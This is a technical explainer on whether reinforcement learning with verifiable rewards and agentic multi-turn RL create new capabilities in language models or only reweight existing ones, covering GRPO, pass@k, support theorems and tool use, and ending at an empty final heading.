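# Whether agentic reinforcement learning produces genuinely new behavior

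## Reinforcement learning on single answers and on tool-using agents

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining. They apply it to tasks with one checkable answer, such as competition mathematics problems, and increasingly to agents, which are models that run programs, query search engines and edit files over many turns. Some researchers think this training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, while others think an agent that works in a live environment can acquire behavior the original model never had.

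### From pretraining to a graded answer

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, to give a fixed body of text, such as pages scraped from the web, as high a probability as they can. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a kind of imitation. Sampling one token after another from the trained model produces new text. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability based on everything in its context. "Base model" here means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. In some experiments that model has only been pretrained, but in many agent experiments its developers have already tuned it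 to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from such a model and a set of tasks whose results a program can check. A common algorithm for it is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step goes like this. The model attempts the same mathematics problem eight times, and because it samples its tokens, the eight attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward R of 1 or 0. GRPO then turns each reward into an "advantage":

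A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say two of the eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt carries that attempt's advantage. The algorithm nudges the weights so that the tokens of the right attempts become more likely in their contexts and the tokens of the wrong attempts less likely. A cap limits how far one step can push, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the starting one. Then comes the next batch of problems, with a slightly altered model. (*DeepSeekMath* itself sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Under RLVR a mechanical check takes that model's place.)

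The model never sees a worked solution. It learns only from text it wrote itself and the verdict on each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out.

### One agent episode

An agent might be asked to fix a program that computes each customer's average order value but crashes for some customers. The prompt gives the agent a bug report and a list of commands. Its first action is to run the tests. The environment returns an observation, here an error message that points to a division by zero on line 14 of one file. The agent reads the file, edits line 14 so that a customer without orders has an average of 0, and runs the tests again. The crash is gone, but a different test now fails because the monthly report requires an empty value there.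 The agent changes the line again, sees the tests pass, and declares the task finished. A grading program then runs the full test suite on the files as the agent left them.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on real tasks of this sort, bug fixes and feature requests from SWE-Gym, a collection built on public code repositories. The number of turns mattered a good deal. With at most 10 tool calls, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% before training and 3% after. With 40 calls it went from 4% to 22%. (The room for text doubled as well, from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, so the extra calls may not deserve all the credit.)

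The whole record of prompt, actions and observations is a trajectory. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) writes its probability as a product over the agent's turns:

π(trajectory | task) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_T | s_T)

Here a_t is the action at turn t, and s_t is everything in the context before it: the task and the earlier actions and observations. The error message appears only in s_t, to the right of the bar. It changes which action the agent is likely to take next, but the policy assigns no probability to the message itself, because the environment produced it.

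Training can use the same algorithm as before. According to *EnvRL* (2026), most agentic reinforcement learning still relies on GRPO or a close relative, with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of the episode. So the agent makes eight attempts from the same starting files, the grader scores them, and training reinforces every action in a successful attempt equally, including the mistaken first edit to line 14.

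Zhang and colleagues formally describe the difference as one between two kinds of decision process. A single-answer task has one step, in which the model receives a prompt and gives a response. An agent's task has many steps, and the state of the environment changes along the way. The agent sees only part of that state. Some of its actions fetch information, and others alter the environment.

### Two views of what the training adds

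The case that reinforcement learning only reweights existing behavior starts from the fact that the model writes its own training text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the space of possible texts is enormous and that pretraining guides the model to a small, sensible part of it. An attempt that strays far from this part is almost always nonsense, so it earns no reward and training makes it less likely. The attempts that do earn reward are mostly ones the base model would already write occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that the problems that most need a new line of reasoning are those with no correct attempt, and these give no training signal. Yue and colleagues' measurements on mathematics fit this account, since their base models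 caught up with the trained ones when both had enough attempts.

There is also a formula behind the word "reweighting". Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the objective that many developers use: maximize reward, minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model's distribution p₀. The best possible policy under this objective is

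q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y a response, R the reward and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies what was there. With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct response gains the same factor, exp(1/β), over every wrong one. If 1% of the base model's answers are correct, a factor of 99 makes that half, which takes a β of about 0.22. A response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This is an idealized optimum, though, and it assumes the penalty. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out when they compared algorithms, and their trained models still did not pull clearly ahead at 256 attempts, so the argument from sampling probably does more of the work than the formula.

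Advocates of interaction reply that both arguments are about a model working only from its own text. The error message in the episode above did not exist until the program ran, so it is in no pretraining corpus, and the agent's next action depends on it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent must search for the film, read the director's name in the result, and search for that name. An agent limited to one search per attempt cannot answer the question, however many attempts it gets, unless it guesses or already knows the answer. Training on such episodes reinforces responses to situations the model could not have produced by itself, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that it enlarges the set of problems an agent can solve. Yue and colleagues, though skeptical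 of single-answer training, name multi-turn interaction as one way for models to generate novel experience and learn from it.

I don't think this refutes the reweighting view as it stands, because an untrained agent that runs the same tests gets the same error message.

The agent receives the information through its context with or without training. A claim of new behavior therefore needs evidence that training changes how the agent uses that information.

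Whether agentic reinforcement learning produces new behavior matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If training only reweights behaviors the base model already has, the trained model's goals may stay close to those it acquired in pretraining, and researchers could learn much about it by studying the base model. If long training in an environment can build behavior from scratch, there is less reason to expect either.

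### Counting attempts

Most experiments on this question use a measure with the name pass@k: the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 64, this gives 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, so a model that almost always fails on a single attempt solves the problem nearly half the time when it has 64. GRPO can reinforce a correct attempt only if the group contains one. By the same formula, at p = 1%, a group of eight does so only about 8% of the time.

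Researchers do not know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c successes and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For agents, Zhai and colleagues also limit each attempt to T turns and write the result as Pass@(k,T).

A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. Even with a true success rate of 4.6% per attempt, it would fail 64 times in a row one time in twenty. A higher pass@64 after training can also result from reweighting alone. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, pass@64 rises from 47% to practically 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. At 1,024 attempts, both models would score close to 100%. In mathematics, however, more attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right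 number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems.

### Three senses of "new"

People who argue about whether an agent's behavior is new often mean different things by "new", and evidence for one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

*Tool-supplied success* is success that occurs because a tool provides information the model lacks, such as today's exchange rate, the exact product of two long numbers, or an error message. It requires no training. For example, a base model's arithmetic improves as soon as it can use a calculator.

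*Newly reached success* means success on a task that the untrained agent, with the same tools and turn limit, failed in every one of a stated number of attempts.

*A new kind of step* is an action that the untrained agent does not produce even in the same situation, with identical files, history and error message. To test for one, researchers can freeze the context and sample the next action from both the trained and untrained agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 actions from each agent per situation. It compared the average quality of the actions, which doesn't directly test whether any are new. It also measured how probable the trained agent's actions were under the base model, which is closer to such a test.

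After training, an agent can succeed at a task it used to fail without taking any new kind of step. Suppose a task has ten steps and the untrained agent takes the right action half the time at each. It completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, and its pass@64 is 6%. If training raises the success rate per step from 50% to 80%, the agent completes the task in 11% of attempts and its pass@64 exceeds 99%. An experimenter who allows 64 attempts would most likely record that only the trained agent can solve the task, although the untrained agent took each action in the solution half the time.

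Li and Liu instead base the distinction on a model's "accessible support," the behaviors it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They include these practical limits because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strict sense almost nothing is out of reach. Capability elicitation makes behaviors inside the accessible support more likely, while capability creation changes the support itself. They describe a gradient from "basins" of behavior that the model produces readily, through "tails" that appear only under repeated sampling and "barriers" that a model can cross only through a series of unlikely intermediate states, to an unsupported region where there is nothing to reinforce. They argue that whether reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) elicits or creates capabilities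 depends on where the candidate behaviors come from.

Newly reached success is roughly what Li and Liu would count as creation, though with a larger budget the same result can count as elicitation from a tail instead. They accept this, and say that the regions depend on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the available compute. Tools are harder to classify because Li and Liu list tool use and interaction among the ways to expand what a model can reach, so a search engine could count toward creation even if the weights never changed. Keeping tool-supplied success separate avoids crediting the training with the search engine's contribution. Their barriers also seem to include both paths that need one very unusual action and paths that need many ordinary actions to go right in a row. Only the unusual action would be a new kind of step.

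*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes those two cases by testing whether the base model ever samples a complete solution and whether it can perform each component skill separately. If it does both, training amplifies the solutions it already samples. If it has the skills but never samples a complete solution, Qu calls the task "composition-limited", and if it lacks the skills, "acquisition-limited". In Qu's synthetic tasks with three small language models, checkpoints that performed every component reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning when they sampled no complete solutions during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills, complete solutions appeared occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

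## Why training on single answers looks like reweighting

The reweighting formula takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. Keep the earlier notation and write π(y) for the trained model's probability of response y. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p₀, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the sums merge:

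J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The denominator is Z times the formula's q(y), so

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q)

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = q, so q is the best policy.

Suppose the base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, β is 0.2, and the reward is 1 or 0. The factor for correct responses is e⁵, about 148.4. Correct responses now weigh 0.05 × 148.4 = 7.42 and wrong ones still weigh 0.95, so the success rate becomes 7.42 / 8.37, or about 89%. A base rate of 0% stays at 0% however small β is. The proportions among correct solutions also stay the same, so if the base model writes one correct proof four times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

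Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, derive the same formula (their β is the inverse of the one here, so 0.2 becomes 5) and show that as the penalty approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model with all wrong responses removed. They conclude that training without a penalty also stays anchored to the base model, but this doesn't follow from the formula. With no penalty, J is the average reward, so every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that repeats a single solution and one that uses a method the base model never wrote. Anything that keeps training without a penalty close to the base model must therefore come from how the training finds its solutions.

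### A theorem about zero probability

Wu and colleagues' support-preservation theorem is about that search. It holds that every correct response the trained model can produce already had a probability above zero under the base model:

supp(π) ⊆ supp(p₀)

The proof applies the sampling argument to responses with probability exactly zero, which never appear in a batch, so no update can reward them. It follows that, with unlimited attempts, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

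This argument rules out almost nothing for a real language model. The softmax function, the last step in computing a token's probability, never returns zero, so the base model gives some probability to a correct proof of every theorem whose proof fits in a response. With unlimited attempts, both the base model and the trained model would prove all of these theorems. The argument also treats responses as separate entries in a table, but in a neural network they share weights, so rewarding one solution changes the probability of others that the model never sampled.

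Wu and colleagues acknowledge the softmax problem and replace zero with a small threshold ε, for example 1 in 10,000. A model's "empirical support" is then the set of correct responses with a probability above ε. Training expands this set when it raises a correct response above ε and shrinks it when it pushes one below. They also prove an upper bound on how much probability an update can give to responses under the threshold, but the bound contains the term √(2δ), where δ caps how far the model has already moved from the base in KL divergence. Once δ passes 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, because no probability can be greater than 1. The step from 5% to 89% above corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.3, which is well past that point.

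Empirical support is also hard to apply to long answers. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote about 10,400 tokens per mathematics answer, with an average entropy (uncertainty about the next token) of 0.44. A typical answer of that kind has a probability of roughly e^−4,600, so practically no individual answer is in any model's empirical support. The experiments therefore count the problems that a model solves by any route. This is sensible, but it cannot detect a new method for a problem that the base model already solves another way.

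### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues made such counts for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they compared purely pretrained models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on two sets of problems. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME24). The prompts for both the pretrained and the GRPO-trained versions contained no worked examples.

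The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Two other trained models with strong competition results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30% with one attempt but also lost their lead as attempts increased. On AIME24, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved.

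The programming and visual experiments showed the same pattern, though their starting models had already had instruction tuning or similar training. In a separate run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six algorithms performed similarly, and using 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its base.

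Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would plausibly write the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. They drew 16 responses from each model for two AIME24 problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own responses, so the trained model was writing the kind of text that the base model was most likely to write.

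Two problems is a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor way to detect new behavior because it averages over every token in a solution. If a 1,000-token solution has one decisive token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 to the total negative log-probability, or 0.0138 per token, and raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

Distillation, where a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every k they tried. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns. The contrast fits the argument from sampling, since the teacher's text doesn't have to come from the student. But making rare solutions common can also raise a pass@k curve, in distilled models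 as much as in any others.

### Why the base model overtakes

The formula for reweighting cannot produce the overtaking, though the overtaking is often cited as evidence for reweighting. Under the formula, the success rate on every problem rises or stays the same, so pass@k can never fall. A revised version of Wu and colleagues' paper proves this. Since the overtaking does occur, real training must be doing something worse than ideal reweighting.

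If a base model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 26% to about 48%. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the model now usually fails the second problem even with 256 attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, under a stated assumption, that a gain in pass@1 from concentrating probability always reduces success on some prompt.

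GRPO's sampling may explain such losses. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one only about 15% of the time. In the other rounds, nothing reinforces the rare solution, while updates from easier problems keep changing the weights it depends on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost. It also tests a training method that protects these problems, and attributes most of the method's advantage to avoiding the losses.

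### How the budget decides the verdict

Wu and colleagues allowed more attempts than Yue and colleagues, with 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They mainly compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a model trained from it in ProRL, an unusually long reinforcement learning run. Across 3,404 questions in the revised paper, both models solved 2,400 and neither solved 805. The base model alone solved 163, and the trained model alone solved 36. Two 7B models trained by other groups also lost more questions than they gained: one lost 56 and gained 28, and the other lost 86 and gained 26.

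So losses outnumber gains, but there are some gains, and whether something counts as a gain depends on how many attempts the experimenter samples. The puzzle results, given as the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts, show this.

| Puzzle | Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | Base | 0 | 2 | 32 | 48 | 100 (8,192) |
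| | Trained | 18 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Coloring a 20-vertex graph | Base | 0 | 2 | 25 | 41 | 90 (4,096) |
| | Trained | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Box-moving plans | Base | 2 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 35 (16,384) |
| | Trained | 10 | 21 | 29 | 37 | 49 |
| Family relationships | Base | 14 | 56 | 90 | 100 | 100 (1,024) |
| | Trained | 84 | 86 | 86 | 88 | 88 |

Wu and colleagues classify the dice puzzles as preserved support and the graph puzzles as expanded support. The base model's curves on the two are similar up to 1,024 attempts. It then reached 100% on the dice puzzles at 8,192 attempts, while sampling on the graph puzzles stopped at 4,096, with the base model at 90% and still improving. With eight attempts, both would look like major new abilities. Box-moving is a better candidate for real expansion because the gap between the base and trained models persists across all 16,384 attempts,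 although the base model is still improving there too.

Even 8,192 consecutive failures show only, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000, Wu and colleagues' example threshold, would take about 30,000 consecutive failures. Ideal reweighting can also raise a problem's success rate above any such threshold. At β = 0.2, it raises a rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 670. An expansion of empirical support therefore doesn't refute the reweighting account.

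Some apparent expansion comes from formatting. The base model often gave answers in a form the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, whereas the trained model had learned the accepted format by practicing on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more lenient before counting, but they still list better formatting as a possible cause of the remaining gains. The other possible cause they list is that training makes partly reliable subskills work together more often.

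### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The opposite objection is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability by counting lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning before the answer, are correct. An 8B reasoning model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for every K up to 1,024.

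They also explain why a reward based only on answers would improve the reasoning. Say 20% of a model's attempts contain valid reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning leads to it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation is 0.44. In a large GRPO group, attempts with valid reasoning then get an average advantage of +1.46, and flawed ones get −0.36. A flawed attempt that reaches the right answer gets +1.69, the same as a valid one that does, but most flawed attempts reach a wrong answer. The result requires only a large group with mixed rewards and valid reasoning that is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce a right answer.

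This explains well why training improves reasoning, but it also describes reweighting, because training reinforces valid reasoning that the model already produces in some of its attempts. The trained model's lead at K = 1,024 doesn't prove that its reasoning is new either, since a base model that writes a fully valid solution once in 2,000 attempts has only a 40% chance of writing one within 1,024.

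Yue and colleagues checked some of the base model's successes by hand to see whether they were lucky. They took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and looked for at least one valid line of reasoning for each. On GSM8K, they found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, they found one for 5 of the base model's 6 problems, excluding an ambiguous seventh, and 4 of the trained model's 6. The samples are small, but they show no sign that the base model depends more on luck. The programming results support the same conclusion, since a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by accident.

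The automated judge may also favor the trained model. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a correct but terse solution could fail, and the base model writes much less reasoning. On Wu and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks, the base model Qwen2.5-32B averaged about 1,400 tokens per response, compared with about 5,000 for the trained DAPO-32B. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base model's curve on some benchmarks, but they don't fully explain why it overtakes the trained model's.

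### The question in 2026

Research in 2026 has shifted toward tracking individual problems during training, and the results make it hard to maintain that nothing new becomes solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the initial model could not solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solved, so the gains did not show in the total. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from a problem while all eight attempts fail, so the gain presumably came once later attempts succeeded. Pass@256 could fall when updates were restricted to problems the model already solved more often.

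A model can make such gains without learning any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes them to what it calls a multiplicative barrier. As in the earlier ten-step example, the chances of success at each step multiply, so small improvements in familiar steps, gained by practicing on solvable problems, can lead to success on the whole chain. This seems to me the best available explanation of the newly solved problems. If it is right, reweighting still describes how single steps change, but not which problems a model can solve.

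*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) concludes that adding random noise to a model's weights during training induces genuinely new modes of reasoning. The noise is meant to make the model's attempts vary more. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method gave a higher pass@k than standard GRPO at large k, but a somewhat lower one at small k. The paper's evidence for new modes of reasoning is that the responses differ more from one another in meaning and in the operations they use. But responses can be varied without being new to the base model. Beating standard GRPO also doesn't show that the method beats the base model, which often beats standard GRPO itself at large k.

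The measurements by Yue, Wu and Wen and their colleagues cover models only up to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger ones. Prolonged training and carefully staged curricula may also expand a model's abilities more than an ordinary run does. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that expanding support requires an additional mechanism, such as curricula, distillation, search or tool use. Yue and colleagues tested only single answers, not the multi-turn interaction that they name as a possible way past the limit.

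## What tools and observations add before any training

An agent writes only part of its trajectory, and the environment supplies the rest. The probability of the whole trajectory therefore has two kinds of factor, one for each action and one for each observation:

P(trajectory | task) = π(a₁ | s₁) × env(o₁ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × env(o₂ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here o_t is the observation that follows action a_t, and env(o_t | s_t, a_t) is the probability that the environment returns it. The earlier product over an agent's turns contained only the π factors. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the full product for reinforcement learning in general.

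Training changes the π factors but not the env factors, because a search engine handles a query the same way whichever agent sends it.

### The environment cancels out

Take the question about the nationality of a film's director. Suppose an untrained agent searches for the film with probability 0.2, and the search engine returns a page with the director's name with probability 0.6. The agent then searches for that name with probability 0.3, and the engine returns the nationality with probability 0.9. The whole trajectory has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 3.2%. If training raises the two action probabilities to 0.8 and 0.7, the trajectory's probability becomes 30.2%, which is 9.3 times as high. The actions alone give the same factor, since (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 9.3. In general:

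P_trained / P_untrained = [π(a₁ | s₁) / p₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / p₀(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The KL penalty simplifies in the same way. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a paper on web agents, the penalty sums log-ratios of action probabilities and has no term for the pages the agent receives.

If the environment has no randomness, the reweighting formula for single answers carries over to agents with one change. The starting distribution is now that of the base model together with its tools:

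q(trajectory) = P_untrained(trajectory) × exp(R / β) / Z

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model in the single-answer formula as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. For an agent, the prior includes the environment. The formula still preserves support, so an agent trained under it cannot produce a trajectory that the untrained agent could never produce with its tools.

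The environment factors cancel only if both agents face the same environment. If the trained agent gets more turns, a better search engine or different starting files, the factors differ and some of the improvement comes from the environment. The same problem arises when the environment learns too, for example when developers retrain a simulated user alongside the agent.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) applied the formula directly, reweighting an agent's attempts without changing the model's weights. They ran 15 attempts in parallel. Partway through, a second model predicted how much reward each attempt would still earn, and the method dropped weak attempts and duplicated strong ones. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.01 with one attempt, 0.31 with the best of 15 independent attempts, and 0.35 with this reweighting. With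 25 attempts, an untrained Qwen2.5-3B beat the score that another group had reported for the same model after GRPO training. The comparison favors the untrained agent, which kept whichever of its 25 attempts earned the most reward, but a lot of success was still available before any training.

### Random observations

Many environments are partly random, such as when a website fails to load or a search engine changes its ranking. An agent can change how often it visits the website, but not how often it loads. Multiplying the probability of each whole trajectory by exp(R / β) ignores this difference, because it makes lucky observations more likely as well as good actions.

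Suppose an agent has to report a figure. It can copy an old value from a saved table, which always earns a reward of 0.6, or visit a website with the current value. The website loads 30% of the time and then earns a reward of 1, and otherwise the agent gets 0. The base model chooses each option half the time, and β is 0.2. Multiplying trajectories by exp(R / β) gives these weights:

- saved table: 0.5 × e³ = 10.0
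- website loads: 0.15 × e⁵ = 22.3
- website fails: 0.35 × 1 = 0.35

The agent would visit the website 69% of the time, and the site would load on 98% of those visits. No policy can achieve this. Levine explains that such a calculation assumes the agent has some control over the environment, which makes it too willing to take risks. His correction is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the policy change. With the base model as the starting point, the best policy is then

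π(a | s) = p₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected later value of action a: the average, over the observations that might follow, of the reward the agent can still earn minus the penalty it will still pay. In the example, Q is 0.6 for the table and 0.3 for the website. The weights become 0.5 × e³ = 10.0 and 0.5 × e¹·⁵ = 2.2, so the agent should visit the website only 18% of the time.

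The probability of the highest-reward trajectory, in which the website loads, therefore falls from 15% to about 5%. Ideal reweighting of single answers never makes the best response less likely. But each action's new probability is still its old probability times a positive number, so the randomness doesn't make any new action possible.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives the same kind of optimum for mathematics agents that use tools. Its equations contain an extra term for the environment's randomness. This term disappears when the history fully determines each observation, as it does with a calculator. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment as part of the prior, so in a random environment their formula would also favor lucky observations. Such luck can help a method that keeps the best of 15 finished attempts, but not a trained agent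 that gets only one.

### A decision problem without observations

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the usual way of training language models to give single answers to mathematics problems turns reinforcement learning into a degenerate decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens the model has written so far, and each action only adds a token to that text. The model could therefore choose its entire response before writing the first word and lose nothing. Samineni and colleagues describe this task as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees one situation (the prompt), makes one choice (the whole response) and receives one payoff.

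They also object to how GRPO assigns credit, since every token in a response gets the same advantage. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the KL penalty and the cap on step size are removed, the update weights correct and incorrect responses by the model's success rate. Apart from that weighting, it is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, which a checker has sorted into ones to imitate and ones to avoid.

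Samineni and colleagues compared that simpler method, sorted fine-tuning with equal weights for correct and incorrect responses, with GRPO. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with sorted fine-tuning and 92.1% with GRPO, while Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 76.4% and 78.2%. The gap was larger on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, where the 1.5B model scored 65.9% with sorted fine-tuning and 71.4% with GRPO.

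This form of GRPO also divides an attempt's advantage by its length, so each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. In the Countdown runs, incorrect responses eventually grew much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. Samineni and colleagues conclude that longer responses are weak evidence that a model has learned to reason.

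They also suggest that current methods refine abilities the pretrained model already has. The equivalence with fine-tuning doesn't establish this by itself, because it describes only a single update. A model that repeatedly trains on its own best responses could still end up far from where it started.

Observations remove the first of the two simplifications. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's next state as the old history, the action, the observation and the updated state of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. An agent that chooses everything in advance now does worse. Suppose a fault lies in one of eight files, and a test can show which half of a group of files contains it. An agent that uses each result to choose the next test always finds the file in three tests, while one that chooses all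 its actions beforehand, including its final answer, is right one time in eight.

The second simplification, the shared advantage, usually remains in agent training. The derivation by Samineni and colleagues depends on this simplification, not on who wrote the text in the context, so it also applies to agents trained with GRPO. These agents face a real sequential decision problem, but they learn by imitating their successful attempts and avoiding their failed ones.

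### A proof that tools expand support

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, aim to prove that tools give a language model abilities it otherwise lacks. They compare a text-only model with the same model connected to a tool such as a Python interpreter, using Wu and colleagues' notion of empirical support, with its threshold ε. Their theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's.

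The proof uses a random function H. For each new input, H returns a string of m random bits, and it returns the same string whenever the input is the same. The problem is to find H(x). There is no pattern to reason about, so a model without access to H has to guess, and its guess is right with probability 2^−m. A model with access calls H and copies the result. If the two models write the rest of the solution with equal probability, then

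text-only probability = tool-using probability × 2^−m

With m = 20, a solution that the tool-using model produces half the time has a probability of about 1 in 2 million under the text-only model. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, that solution is within the tool-using model's empirical support but outside the text-only model's. Lin and Xu describe H as an idealized version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. Guessing 256 random bits succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ tries.

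This part of the proof is sound, but the part meant to show that the tool-using model loses nothing has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that the model can produce any text-only solution by never calling the tool. That shows the solution's probability stays above zero, but the theorem requires it to stay above ε. If a text-only model writes a certain solution with probability 1.5ε, and the same model calls Python in half its attempts once it has the option, the solution's probability can fall to 0.75ε. Counting only correct responses, as Wu and colleagues do, repairs the theorem for the random function with a large m, because the text-only model then has no correct response above the threshold to lose. This repair doesn't work for ordinary problems, where a model can lose some of its solutions when it gains access to a tool.

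Cheng and colleagues observed such losses when they gave Qwen3 models a Python tool on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, without training them to use it. The 30B thinking model, which writes long reasoning before it answers, fell from 66% to 58% in accuracy and from 79% to 68% in pass@4. It made almost no tool calls, so the loss must have come from the changed prompt. The 30B instruct model did call the tool, about 1.4 times per attempt, and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 39.5%.

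### What fits in a token budget

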